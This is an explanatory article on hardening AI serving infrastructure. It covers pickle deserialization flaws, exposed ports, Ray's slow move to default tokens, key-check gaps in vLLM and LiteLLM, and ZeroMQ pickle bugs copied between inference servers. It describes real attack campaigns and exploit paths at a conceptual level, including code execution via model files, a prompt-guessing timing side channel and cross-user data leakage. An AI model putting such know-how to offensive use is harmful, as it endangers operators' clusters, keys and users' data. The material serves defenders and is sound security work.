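# Hardening the AI software stack: secure defaults, isolation and memory safety

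## The AI software stack and how it fails

The AI software stack is the software between the hardware and an AI application. It covers the drivers that operate graphics processors (GPUs), the frameworks that carry out a model's arithmetic, and the programs that load models, answer requests over a network, spread work across machines and route traffic. Hardening the stack means changing these programs, or the environment they run in, so that an attacker who reaches them gains little. Engineers developed most of the methods before today's AI, for web servers, browsers and operating systems.

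The AI software stack is new. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of network software that appeared within roughly two years. Individuals and small teams with limited security expertise often run this software, frequently where untrusted networks can reach it directly.

### From download to answered request

Suppose a company wants to run a published language model on its own machines. The model consists mostly of weights, the numbers produced by training. To share them, the developer converts the objects that hold them in a program's memory into a file, which is called serialization. The company's software then rebuilds the objects from the file, which is called deserialization.

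The model file comes from a hub, a website where anyone can publish models. The company trusts the publisher, often a stranger, and the file itself is the outside input. Many models have circulated in pickle, Python's serialization format, whose files are small programs that can import and call functions when loaded. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, scans uploads for suspicious imports. Its *Pickle Scanning*, a page from the scanner's early days, warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are still responsible for checking files.

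A model loader then reads the file. In PyTorch, a widely used framework, the loader is the function torch.load. PyTorch's *Security Policy* says that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model amounts to running untrusted code. TensorFlow's developers at Google take the same position. Both teams advise users to run such models in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

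Loading the file also passes its contents to native code, meaning code that a compiler has translated into the processor's own instructions. Python is slow at arithmetic, so frameworks with a Python interface do the heavy computation in languages such as C++. Debian Linux's package of PyTorch 2.6.0 has about 1.28 million lines of Python and 0.90 million lines of C++. The choice of language affects memory safety, the property that a program cannot read or write outside the memory it validly holds. Python checks each access to a list as the program runs, while C++ mostly leaves that check to the programmer.

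The next part of the stack is the inference server, a program such as vLLM, SGLang, Triton or Ollama that loads a model and answers requests to it over a network. Every request is outside input and can contain more than text. A client of vLLM, for example, may send the web address of an image, which the server then fetches. vLLM's *Security* documentation warns that, unless the operator lists the permitted domains, a client can point the server at internal services that the client could not reach directly, which is called server-side request forgery. The image then passes through a decoding library. The *SECURITY.md* file of llama.cpp, another popular program for running models, notes that the security of such libraries varies. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted 244 dynamic libraries that vLLM imports. The server also loads its own cache folders without verifying their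 contents. Some of those contents can include code, so the operator has to trust everyone who can write to the folders.

A server receives requests by listening on a port, a number the operating system uses to direct incoming connections to the right program. The server also binds to an address, which determines who can connect. The loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1, is reachable only from the same machine. Binding to 0.0.0.0 opens the port on every network the machine belongs to, which may include the public internet. Ollama binds to 127.0.0.1 on port 11434 by default, and a user can change this with one setting. People make such changes without understanding their effect. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites a developer's report that users of the image generator ComfyUI had exposed more than 1,000 installations by blindly starting the program with 0.0.0.0.

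A model that is too large or too heavily used for one machine has to run on several. A cluster scheduler such as Ray starts processes on many machines and passes work among them. Ray is designed to run the code submitted to it, and it does not distinguish a training experiment from an intruder's program. According to Ray's *Security* documentation, anyone who can reach the ports of its dashboard or job service can run arbitrary code on the cluster. vLLM's developers therefore treat a whole Ray cluster as a single trust domain. By default, vLLM copies most environment variables from the main process to the workers, including any access tokens for model hubs or cloud storage.

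Users' requests often reach the server through a gateway, which gives applications one address for many models, some on the company's machines and others at commercial providers. The gateway holds the company's keys for those providers, so the company relies on it to protect its spending as well as its data. A flaw in one gateway, LiteLLM, could make it forward an attacker's request with the company's provider key attached. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes decoy AI services built to record attacks, including one that imitates a LiteLLM gateway with this flaw.

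The operating system's kernel, the program with full control of the machine, is at the bottom of the stack. Other programs must make system calls to the kernel to open a file, send data or use a GPU, and the kernel refuses calls for which a program lacks permission. The GPU driver turns requests into commands for the chip. On Linux, part of the driver runs inside the kernel, where a bug can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The driver's input comes from the inference server, so an attacker who controls the server also controls that input. The term "GPU kernel" means something unrelated, a small program that runs on the GPU. Shi and colleagues point out that the CPU mostly schedules these programs, while most of the users' private data is in GPU memory.

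### Four kinds of failure

Attackers can abuse a service that accepts requests from anyone, even if its code has no bugs. Anyone who finds the port can use the GPUs at the owner's expense and copy or tamper with the models. Some workflow tools are designed to run code, and Yang and colleagues note that an attacker who reaches one of these can take over the host. This is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on a machine over a network. The usual remedy is an authentication token, a secret string that a client must send before the service accepts its request.

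A file that runs code when loaded can reach machines that no outsider can contact, because the operator brings it in. Nguyen and colleagues read 753 posts from security discussions on Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub and found 85 instances of unsafe deserialization. Fixing a flaw in one program can leave it in similar programs. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from a known flaw in the training tool LLaMA-Factory, which let a user name an adapter (a small add-on to a model) that the program would load unsafely with torch.load. They then found the same weakness in a similar tool, ms-swift. A search for matching code could have missed it, because ms-swift put the user's path into a command that only later led to torch.load. Messages between programs carry the same danger when the programs serialize them with pickle.

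A memory error in native code can give an attacker the same control through a file or request that contains no program. Malformed input makes the software write past the end of the memory it has set aside, and a skilled attacker can choose the input so that the overwrite changes which code runs next. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in PyTorch. A crafted model file could corrupt memory and possibly lead to code execution, even with the loading mode meant to keep code out switched on.

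In the remaining failure, one of these has already succeeded and the compromised process reaches the host or its neighbours. Operators commonly run servers in containers. A container is a set of processes with its own view of files and network, but it shares the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can give an attacker in one container access to all the others. Users who share a single server can also be exposed to each other. Shi and colleagues used a known remote code execution flaw in an older vLLM to replace the function that looks up which blocks of GPU memory belong to which request with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, greeted the model at the same moment and gave their names, both got the answer "Hello, Alice!" The GPU had run only its normal programs. Stronger isolation around the server would not have helped, since both users'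 data was inside it. Shi and colleagues propose encrypting each user's data under a separate key and tracking which user owns each region of GPU memory, which reduced throughput by between 4 and 10.7 per cent.

Some attacks fall outside this scheme. Dong and colleagues studied 232 vulnerabilities published with enough detail to compare their causes. Among the patterns that recurred across projects, 16 cases involved exhausting a server's resources, 13 involved bypassing access controls, and 9 involved deserialization during model loading. Authentication does little to stop attacks by legitimate customers. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang using only valid requests from a client with ordinary access, and developers confirmed 10 of them. vLLM also leaks information through its response times.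 It responds faster when another user has recently sent the same opening words, so a client can test guesses about other people's prompts.

### Vulnerability records and severity scores

A CVE is an identifier for one publicly recorded software vulnerability. Many entries carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether the attack works over a network, whether it requires an account, and how much harm it does. A formula then converts the answers into the score.

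Severity scores are less exact than they look. An earlier flaw in PyTorch's loader scores 9.3 in OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), which uses version 4.0 of the scoring system, and 9.8 in OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), which uses version 3.1. The PyTorch memory flaw scores 8.8, also under version 3.1. The ratings behind the 8.8 and the 9.8 differ only on whether a user has to take part. Both flaws require someone to load a malicious file, so the one-point gap comes from how two scorers interpreted user participation.

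CVE counts are more misleading. Shi and colleagues list 439 for TensorFlow, which has 1.9 million lines of code, and 18 for PyTorch, which has 2.4 million. TensorFlow is unlikely to be over twenty times as dangerous. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in what each project counts as a vulnerability. PyTorch's maintainers exclude harm from untrusted models and from exposed distributed features, and Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* entry, about code execution through PyTorch's distributed functions, notes that several parties dispute it because the behaviour is intended. Many problems never get a CVE identifier. Nguyen and colleagues found CVE links in only 320 of 312,868 security discussions. However, a classifier had picked out nearly all the discussions, and the most common complaint in their sample was incompatible software, which seldom merits a CVE.

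### Software written for a trusted network

Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that many AI services are open because of how developers design serving software, and not just because of carelessness. In their account, developers assume the software will run on a trusted network and leave the remaining isolation to the operator. Ray's dashboard, for example, had no authentication by design, because a firewall around the cluster was supposed to protect it. When an operator does not set up the firewall, an open service is "the predictable default outcome". As evidence that many operators do not, they cite *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), a study of about 320,000 publicly reachable endpoints.

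The presumption made sense where it began, in laboratories whose members all had accounts on the same machines. A password between two of those machines would have protected little and taken time to set up. Security checks can also slow the work. PyTorch's maintainers cite performance as the reason its distributed functions include no authorization, send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. The software kept its old settings when it moved to shared or cloud-hosted clusters. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, concedes that open access to Ray's dashboard was sufficient for trusted environments but a poor fit for such clusters.

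Ollama fits this account less well. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe binding to all networks as its recommended setup for multiple users, but Ollama's documentation presents this as an option for people who want network access, and the default is the loopback address. The instructions include no warning about who else will then be able to connect, though, and those people may be able to do more than use a model for free. Hammouchi and Lenzini say this setting let attackers remotely exploit Probllama, a 2024 flaw in how Ollama handled file paths.

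A worse weakness of delegation is that an operator can follow the instructions and still be exposed. vLLM has a channel for passing cached data between machines, which its developers meant to listen only on a private address supplied by the operator. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* records that the underlying PyTorch component ignored that address and listened on every interface, and that the channel deserialized incoming data in a way that allowed remote code execution. Few operators would have found the problem by reading their own configuration.

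The pattern keeps recurring in new projects. Dong and colleagues collected 688 AI infrastructure projects on GitHub, including 124 from 2023, 262 from 2025 and 148 from the first quarter of 2026. Many of the projects rebuild the same functions.

Engineers have responded by building some of the protection into the software. They use secure defaults, which are protective settings that stay on unless the user turns them off, and barriers that hold when a setting fails. Two of these barriers, gVisor and microVMs, replace the kernel that ordinary containers share. gVisor is a sandbox that handles a program's system calls in a separate user-space kernel written in Go. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few emulated devices.

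| Failure | Measures meant to prevent it | Measures meant to contain it |
|---|---|---|
| A service accepts anyone | Authentication by default; binding to the loopback address | Firewalls and isolated networks |
| A file runs code when loaded | Formats that cannot carry code; loaders that permit only listed functions; signatures that show who published a model | Sandboxes |
| Native code makes a memory error | Memory-safe languages such as Rust; prompt fixes for reported flaws | Sandboxes |
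| A compromised process reaches the host or its neighbours | gVisor, microVMs and other boundaries stronger than a shared kernel | Separate servers or clusters for users who do not trust one another |

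## Adding authentication to tools that shipped without it

Adding a login to a tool that has been open for years can lock out users' scripts that connect without a password. A login is easy to add to a new server because nobody depends on the server yet. Maintainers of established tools have four main options.

Binding the server to the loopback address allows only programs on the same machine to connect. People who work on that machine are unaffected, but colleagues who open the dashboard from their own computers lose access, as do the other machines in a cluster. A server in a container also becomes unreachable from outside the container, because each container has its own loopback interface. The quickest fix in all these cases is to bind the server to every network interface, which undoes the change.

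The server can instead generate a random token when it first starts and save it in a file where the user's other programs will look for it. On a single machine, this works with no effort from the user. In a cluster, each machine would generate a different token and reject the other machines' tokens, so someone has to copy one token to all the machines first. Scripts that run elsewhere also fail until they have a copy.

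A stricter design makes the server refuse to start until the operator has created a token. This prevents operators from leaving it open by accident, but a routine upgrade can stop a working cluster. The least disruptive option is to let the server start without a token and log a warning. This breaks nothing, but it protects only operators who read the log and act on it.

Ray, the cluster scheduler, has the longest and best-documented history of these choices. Its maintainers took three years to move from no login to requiring tokens by default, and attackers exploited the missing login throughout that time.

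### The dispute over Ray's missing login

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the lack of a login, which let anyone who could reach the job service run code on the cluster. Bishop Fox (2023) noted in December that Ray still did not support authentication.

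In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale denied that the dashboard's missing login was a vulnerability, "or even a bug". Ray exists to run code that people send to it. In Anyscale's view, the security boundary lies outside the cluster, so anyone who can send a request to the dashboard is already inside that boundary and gains no new power from the missing login. The company still promised to add authentication in a later release as an extra layer.

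The CVE record gained a "disputed" tag, which means the CVE programme takes no position on who is right. In March 2024 Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running applications, reported that many scanning tools ignored disputed entries and that the OSV database did not list this one. A team could therefore get a clean scan while running an open cluster. OSV now lists the flaw as *CVE-2023-48022*, with a score of 9.8 and the dispute still noted.

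Attackers had meanwhile broken into hundreds of the open clusters, in a campaign that Oligo Security named ShadowRay, and used most of them to mine cryptocurrency. Many clusters also held passwords for production databases and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. The oldest trace of an intrusion dates from 5 September 2023, nearly three months before the CVE became public, so the attackers probably found the weakness without it.

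A different group repeated the attack on a larger scale. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025), also from Oligo Security, described attackers who used Ray's own scheduling functions to place a malicious job on every machine in a cluster. The attackers limited their mining programs to about 60 per cent of the processors to avoid notice, and killed rival groups' mining programs. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 200,000, up from a few thousand in early 2024. That figure overstates the number of potential victims, because some of the servers were decoys and the researchers had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

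According to Oligo Security, Anyscale delayed adding authorization partly because of its view of the security boundary, and partly because it considered the work complex and likely to break existing users' systems. Oligo says the company regarded the missing authorization as technical debt that it would address in a future version.

### From optional to default tokens

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, added token authentication but left it off by default. Users had to set an environment variable, RAY_AUTH_MODE, to turn it on. Five days before the release, Saglam, writing for Anyscale, had announced that the feature would "ship as an opt-out". An operator who had read only the announcement could have upgraded and wrongly believed that the cluster now required a token.

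On the day of the release, VulnCheck, a company that can assign CVE identifiers, issued a new one for Ray's default of leaving the tokens off. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, shows that VulnCheck withdrew it six days later, on 2 December. MITRE, the non-profit that helps to run the CVE programme, had asked for the withdrawal under the programme's dispute policy. The stated reasons were that the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model, and that the new identifier conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The withdrawal left that older identifier, which is disputed, as the only one for Ray's open default.

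Version 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, a flaw that shows why binding to the loopback address is not enough. A web browser on the developer's machine can reach services on that address. Ray tried to reject browser requests by checking the sender description in each one, but in Firefox and Safari a web page could change that description. An attacker who also tricked the browser into treating the page and the local Ray service as the same site could run commands on the developer's machine. The developer only had to visit the page or see a malicious advertisement.

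On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, recommended tokens as a direct defence, because a malicious page cannot read or guess the token. This defence works even if the browser's own protections fail. Ray had introduced tokens nine months earlier, but they were still optional.

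Ray 2.59 turned on token authentication by default for local clusters, and Anyscale scheduled the same change for every cluster in 2.61. The table shows what each stage means for users who haven't changed any settings. A head node is the machine that coordinates a cluster, and worker nodes are the machines that join it.

| Situation | From 2.52, before 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script starts a new cluster on its own machine | Open | Ray creates a token and requires it | Ray creates a token and requires it |
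| An operator starts a head node without a token | Open | Open, with a warning in the log | Fails to start |
| An operator starts a head node where a token exists | Open | Requires the token | Requires the token |
| A worker node that holds the right token joins a head node that requires it | Fails | Fails | Works |

The last row shows an oddity of the gradual approach. According to Ray's documentation for 2.59, worker nodes ignore an available token unless the operator sets RAY_AUTH_MODE. Without that setting, a worker cannot join a protected head node, even when both run on the same machine and the token file is in place. Creating a token for one purpose can therefore stop the next cluster from assembling.

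Version 2.61 removes this problem and also closes the larger gap. Until its release, an operator who starts a cluster by hand without a token gets only a warning, and clusters of several machines have the most computing power to steal. On 29 November 2026, the current release on Ray's page in the Python Package Index, from which most users install the software, was still 2.60.1.

### How Ray's token works

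Every machine in the cluster, and every program that connects to it, must have the same secret token. Ray looks for the token first in the environment variable RAY_AUTH_TOKEN, then in the file specified by RAY_AUTH_TOKEN_PATH, and then in a file called auth_token in a hidden folder of the user's home directory. If the user has specified a file that is empty or unreadable, Ray stops with an error instead of trying the next location, so a mistyped path cannot cause it to silently use a different token.

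Ray's developers recommend storing the token in a file rather than an environment variable, because other code on the machine may read environment variables. People who write a token into their settings can also end up publishing it with their code. The first risk applies to clusters that run vLLM, which by default copies most environment variables to its worker processes.

Getting the token to every machine is the hard part, and the amount of work depends on how the operator starts the cluster. Under the 2.61 rules, Ray's cluster launcher creates a token if none exists and copies it to the head node, which passes it to each worker node, including those that join later. On Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, an add-on called KubeRay can generate a random token, store it as a Kubernetes secret and supply it to all of the cluster's containers, according to Ray's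 guide to KubeRay. Operators have to copy the token file themselves if they start each machine by hand or run Ray on Spark, an older system for distributed data processing. On Spark, if the workers lack the token, the setup fails only after about two minutes.

Once the cluster is running, each request carries the token in a header, a labelled line that precedes the request's content. *Token Authentication*, a guide for Ray's own developers, explains how they try to make sure that no component skips the check. The parts written in C++ open their connections through one shared function, which attaches the token. The receiving side checks it in code that handles every incoming call, so a new service of this type gets the check automatically. But developers have to add the check to each new HTTP service by hand, and if they forget, that service is left open while the rest of the cluster requires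 a token. Some connections between processes on the same machine are exempt from the check.

Dashboard users paste the token into a prompt, and the browser keeps it for up to 30 days in a cookie that scripts on the page cannot read.

Monitoring systems such as Prometheus, which collect measurements from Ray at regular intervals, fail under the new default until someone gives them the token. An operator can instead exempt the measurements from authentication, which lets anyone who can connect read them but keeps everything else protected.

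Turning tokens off takes more than one setting as well. According to Ray's documentation for 2.61, the operator has to opt out on every machine and every client, because a mismatch in either direction leads to a rejection. A cluster without tokens even rejects requests that contain an authorization header. Operators who put their own login in front of Ray before it had one, and who keep tokens off, must therefore make their proxy remove any such header it adds to the requests it forwards. The benefit of this strictness is that no combination of settings lets a client that expects authentication silently fall back to an open connection.

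A token of this kind has several limits:

- **It travels in plain text.** Over ordinary HTTP, anyone who can watch the network traffic can copy the token and use it. Ray's documentation advises operators to encrypt the connection, for example with an SSH tunnel or a proxy that handles encryption, and not to expose a cluster directly to the internet without encryption.
- **It never expires.** A stolen token works until the operator stops the cluster, restarts it with a new token and gives the new one to every client.
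- **It is the same for everyone.** Ray cannot tell one holder from another, and it cannot let one person view results while another submits jobs. When somebody leaves a team, the only way to withdraw that person's access is to change the token for all.

The token file is also plain text, so Ray's documentation tells users to make it readable only by themselves. For local work, the documentation assumes that the machine has only one user or that its users trust each other.

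On Kubernetes, Ray can check each user's Kubernetes identity instead of relying on a shared secret. An administrator grants each user permission to use a particular cluster and can remove one user without disturbing the others. Someone who runs Ray on a few ordinary servers has no equivalent.

### How other tools changed their defaults

Jupyter Notebook, which many researchers use to write and run Python in a browser, added authentication in version 4.3, released in December 2016. A notebook server runs any code its user types, so an open one is as dangerous as an open Ray cluster. Since that version, the server has generated a random token at each start and opened the user's browser with the token in the web address, so most users never type anything. This worked because the person who starts a notebook is usually the person who uses it. The same is true of Ray's local clusters, which were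 the first Ray clusters to get default tokens, but a cluster of many machines has no such shortcut.

TorchServe, an inference server for PyTorch models, let anyone who could connect to its management interface load a new model. After Oligo Security published a set of attacks on it in October 2023, TorchServe's developers tightened its settings, and in 2024 they required tokens by default. They stopped maintaining it in 2025.

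MCP Inspector changed fastest. Developers use it to test servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Part of it can start other programs on the developer's machine, and that part accepted requests without a login. A malicious web page could reach it through the browser, much as in Ray's case. Version 0.14.1, released in June 2025, added a token for each session and a check on where requests come from. The tool was less than a year old and developers ran it on their own machines, so there was little that the change could break.

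| Tool | Earlier default | New default | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupyter Notebook | No login | Random token at each start, from 2016 | About 5 years from the notebook's first release |
| TorchServe | No login | Token required, from 2024 | Less than 1 year from public disclosure |
| MCP Inspector | No login | Token for each session, from June 2025 | About 2 months from the report to the developers |
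| Ray | No login | Token for local clusters from 2.59, in 2026; for all clusters from 2.61 | About 3 years from public disclosure to the first default |

Other projects have gone only part of the way. MLflow, which stores the results of training runs, added a login in 2023, but the operator has to turn it on. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen, shipped with a login system, but automatic login was on by default and let every visitor in as the administrator. A 2025 release began requiring a key for most requests from other programs but kept automatic login for people who open the page. Automatic login is convenient for one person trying out the tool on a laptop, but it is dangerous once that person moves the same installation to a shared server, because they never see a login page that might prompt them to reconsider the setting.

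Ollama's local server has no login and relies entirely on the loopback address for protection. A user who changes the address to share a model with colleagues removes that protection and has to add a proxy or firewall to replace it. The default protects people who never change the setting, but even a loopback service needs some defence against web pages, as the flaw in Ray's browser check showed.

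Companies that host a service have an easier task, because they control every copy of the software. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway for AI requests as a cloud service, now requires authentication on all new gateways. According to *Cloudflare AI Gateway Makes Authentication One-Way* (2026), a November report on APIs.io, customers who have authentication on cannot turn it off through the dashboard or the API. Applying the requirement to new gateways avoids breaking applications that depend on old ones. Ray's maintainers cannot separate new users from existing ones as easily, because the same upgrade goes to people starting their first cluster and to people who have run one for years.

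### Keys that protect only part of a server

A server can require a key and still answer some requests that lack it. vLLM lets an operator set an API key, but the server checks it only on routes (addresses within the server) that begin with /v1. These routes imitate OpenAI's interface, and most applications use no others. vLLM's security documentation warns that other routes on the same port stay open, including some that run the model. Version 0.33.0 still had this gap in November 2026.

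An operator is unlikely to notice this in an ordinary test, because a request sent to the usual address without the key fails, as it should. vLLM's developers recommend placing the server behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests on the server's behalf, and configuring it to forward only the routes that the operator has listed. The proxy then also blocks any unlisted routes that a future version might add.

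LiteLLM, the gateway that holds a company's keys for commercial AI providers, has had several weaknesses of this sort. In *Off Guard*, Cohen and Shriki (2026) of the cloud security company Wiz examined 3,074 LiteLLM installations that anyone on the internet could reach. About 295 of them (9.6 per cent) either accepted the default master key or required no key. The sample does not cover installations behind a firewall, whose owners may be more careful or may simply rely on the firewall.

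A publicly known default key is hardly better than no key. It may be worse in one respect, because an operator who sees a key in the settings has less reason to suspect a problem. Jupyter and Ray avoid this by generating a random token for each installation.

LiteLLM made the consequences more serious by giving every visitor administrator rights when an operator had set up no authentication. Administrators could add small Python programs that the gateway ran to screen requests, and Cohen and Shriki found that such a program could take over the machine with full system privileges. LiteLLM's developers treated this as a flaw that only a logged-in administrator could exploit, but anyone could exploit it on an installation with the default key.

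Another flaw, CVE-2026-59822, affected even gateways whose operators had chosen a strong key. LiteLLM had separate login code for its MCP connections. Some users of these connections sign in through an outside service such as GitHub, so their tokens are not LiteLLM keys. The developers wanted to pass these tokens on, so the code treated any token that failed the key check as one from an outside service. It never confirmed that an outside service recognised the token, so any text would open a session. Depending on the tools the operator had connected, an intruder could then query a database or read private code. Cohen and Shriki confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public installations and later recorded attackers exploiting it against their decoys.

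LiteLLM's developers have fixed the takeover flaw, the MCP flaw and the automatic administrator rights. An administrator can still make the gateway forward requests to any address, which can expose the credentials of the cloud account it runs in. The developers do not consider this a vulnerability, because administrators are supposed to have that power. Their reasoning, which resembles Anyscale's about Ray, holds only as long as the login keeps attackers out.

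### Should the network or the tool control access?

Anyscale wrote in 2023 that it had considered adding authentication to Ray "very seriously" but had decided against it for fear of creating a "facade of security". It worried that users might trust the login, relax the firewall and end up less safe. Even after promising the feature, Anyscale maintained that no organisation should rely on controls inside Ray to isolate a cluster.

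Later events support part of this argument. The MCP flaw in LiteLLM shows that login code can fail completely, leaving only a network barrier to keep strangers out. Ray's token crosses the network in plain text and gives every holder full control, so it would be a poor sole defence for a cluster on the internet. A proxy or cloud platform can also provide features like individual accounts, encryption and a record of who did what, which a small project would struggle to build well.

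Platforms can make these protections automatic. Red Hat, which sells a Kubernetes-based platform called OpenShift, applies network isolation, authentication and access control to every Ray cluster that a customer creates in OpenShift AI 3.0. The platform controls access outside the tool, as Anyscale advised, and does so by default, so customers do not have to remember to set it up. People who install Ray on their own do not get these defaults.

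Critics replied that a tool without a login could at least have restricted network access by default. In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca said that Ray could have blocked connections from outside the immediate local network, and called it disappointing that the maintainers had disputed the CVE instead. Many deployments left access open. Oligo Security found that Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged people to open the dashboard on every network, as did templates that companies commonly copied to set up Ray in the cloud. The industry experts its researchers asked had not known that the dashboard's job service existed, and operators cannot be expected to protect a service that the documentation has not made clear.

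The browser flaw is a harder case for anyone who would rely on network controls alone. The malicious request came from the browser on the developer's laptop, inside the trusted boundary, so a firewall at the edge of the company's network would have had nothing to block. Only a check inside Ray, or a better browser, could have stopped it.

Anyscale has changed its position too. Saglam wrote in August 2026 that isolation and authentication are "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other", and advised developers to use tokens on their own machines as well as in production. Ray's security documentation still requires operators to enforce isolation outside the cluster. From 2.61, a cluster without that isolation will still require a token for access from the internet, unless the operator has deliberately turned token authentication off.

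## Protecting connections between the parts of a serving cluster

Serving a large model usually involves many processes on several machines, and these processes send messages to each other. Many of these messages travel over separate ports that the login on the server's public interface does not cover.

Serving clusters use many processes partly because some models are too large for a single GPU. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Engineers divide such a model among several GPUs, which send each other partial results as tensors (arrays of numbers).

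Another reason is speed. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each word or part of a word and caches them to avoid computing them again. Some clusters read prompts on one group of machines and write answers on another, so the cache entries have to move between the two. A cluster can also keep the entries for later requests that begin with the same text. The open-source program LMCache does both. Its developers' paper, *LMCache* (2025), reports up to 15 times the throughput when vLLM uses the program for work such as document analysis.

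The processes also exchange commands. According to LMCache's documentation, the cache can run as a separate server so that several vLLM processes can share it and a fault in it does not crash them. The vLLM processes send the server commands to store, look up or clear entries. NVIDIA's *Request Plane* explains that Dynamo, the company's software for coordinating inference servers, has one channel for requests and another for updates about cache entries.

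vLLM's developers describe all communication between its machines as "insecure by default" and tell operators to put the machines on an isolated network. vLLM checks its API key only on web requests, so a program that connects directly to an internal port never has to present it. Ray's token does cover internal connections.

### Sockets that accept code

Many serving programs written in Python exchange messages through a library called ZeroMQ. One program opens a socket, an endpoint for network connections, and others connect to it. ZeroMQ only moves bytes, so the developer must choose how to convert objects to bytes and back. The library's Python version includes a function called recv_pyobj that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Loading a pickle can run code, so anyone who can send a message to a socket read with this function can take over the process that receives it.

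Checking a message after pickle has loaded it is too late, because loading it can already run malicious code. The inference server LMDeploy checked that each message was the kind of request it expected, but only after pickle had finished loading it, as VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains.

LMCache had a less obvious version of the flaw. Its messages used MessagePack, a compact format for plain data such as numbers, text and lists. MessagePack also lets developers define extension types for other kinds of data, and LMCache's developers had used one to carry pickled objects. The socket required no authentication, and the server unpickled these objects while reading a message, before it checked its type.

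The security company JFrog disclosed this flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026, after it had been in LMCache's releases for about a year. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) notes that JFrog's severity score of 9.8 applies to servers that other machines can reach. LMCache's server listens only on its own machine by default, but the project's Kubernetes example made it listen on every network interface, so operators who copied the example exposed the port.

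LMCache's official container images also ran the process as root, the account with full permissions. Root in a container normally has less power than root on the host. But the Kubernetes example gives LMCache's container access to the host's network and shared memory, which removes part of the isolation between the container and the host.

No fix was available on the day of the disclosure, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a vulnerability tracker's entry dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as the first safe one. LMCache's developers replaced pickle with a fixed list of permitted MessagePack types, changed the example to use the loopback address, and stopped running the containers as root. LMCache's *Request Transport*, part of the project's documentation, confirms that the new format removes the attack path described in the CVE.

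### How the flaw spread between projects

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle through several well-known inference servers. Oligo first noticed it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code elsewhere. In some cases developers had copied whole files. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its Max Server.

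The flaw appeared again after Oligo's report. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* describes two more flaws in SGLang that let strangers run code. One is in its feature for generating images and other media, and the other is in its feature for splitting work between machines. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) records an open socket in KTransformers, another program for running models, that unpickles the data it receives.

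| Program | Disclosure or fix | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | October 2024 | JSON, a plain-text data format, instead of pickle |
| vLLM | May 2025 | No fix to the old engine; a newer engine is the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | A cryptographic check on each message |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | MessagePack instead of pickle |
| Sarathi-Serve | Oligo's report | No fix at the time |
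| SGLang | Oligo's report; more flaws in 2026 | Incomplete fixes at the time of Oligo's report |
| KTransformers | July 2026 | Fixed after version 0.6.3 |
| LMDeploy | 2026 | Fixed in version 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | October 2026 | A fixed list of MessagePack types |

vLLM's flaw remains in its old engine, although Oligo counts it as fixed. According to vLLM's own advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the developers decided not to repair the old engine because it had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and the repair would have required extensive changes. An operator who turns it back on and splits a model across machines still has the flaw and has to rely on a secure network.

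The number of servers at risk is unclear. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet by searching for the bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection begins. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers. But many programs unrelated to AI also use ZeroMQ, and the opening bytes do not show whether a program uses pickle.

Developers can also make the same mistake independently, as with the adapter flaw in LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift. Dong and colleagues found that case with their tool INFRASCOPE. Before building it, they examined 251 published vulnerabilities in 18 projects and found that similar features tended to have similar flaws.

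INFRASCOPE starts from a known vulnerability and looks for equivalents in another project, using three agents based on language models:

1. The first agent describes how the known flaw works, including where the attacker's input enters and which check is missing. It also sorts the other project's files by function.
2. The second agent reads the files, beginning with those whose function matches the flawed code. It records which files it has read and which ideas it has rejected, so that it does not repeat work when its context fills up.
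3. The third agent checks whether an attacker's input could really reach the dangerous operation. Where possible, it writes a test attack and runs it in an isolated container.

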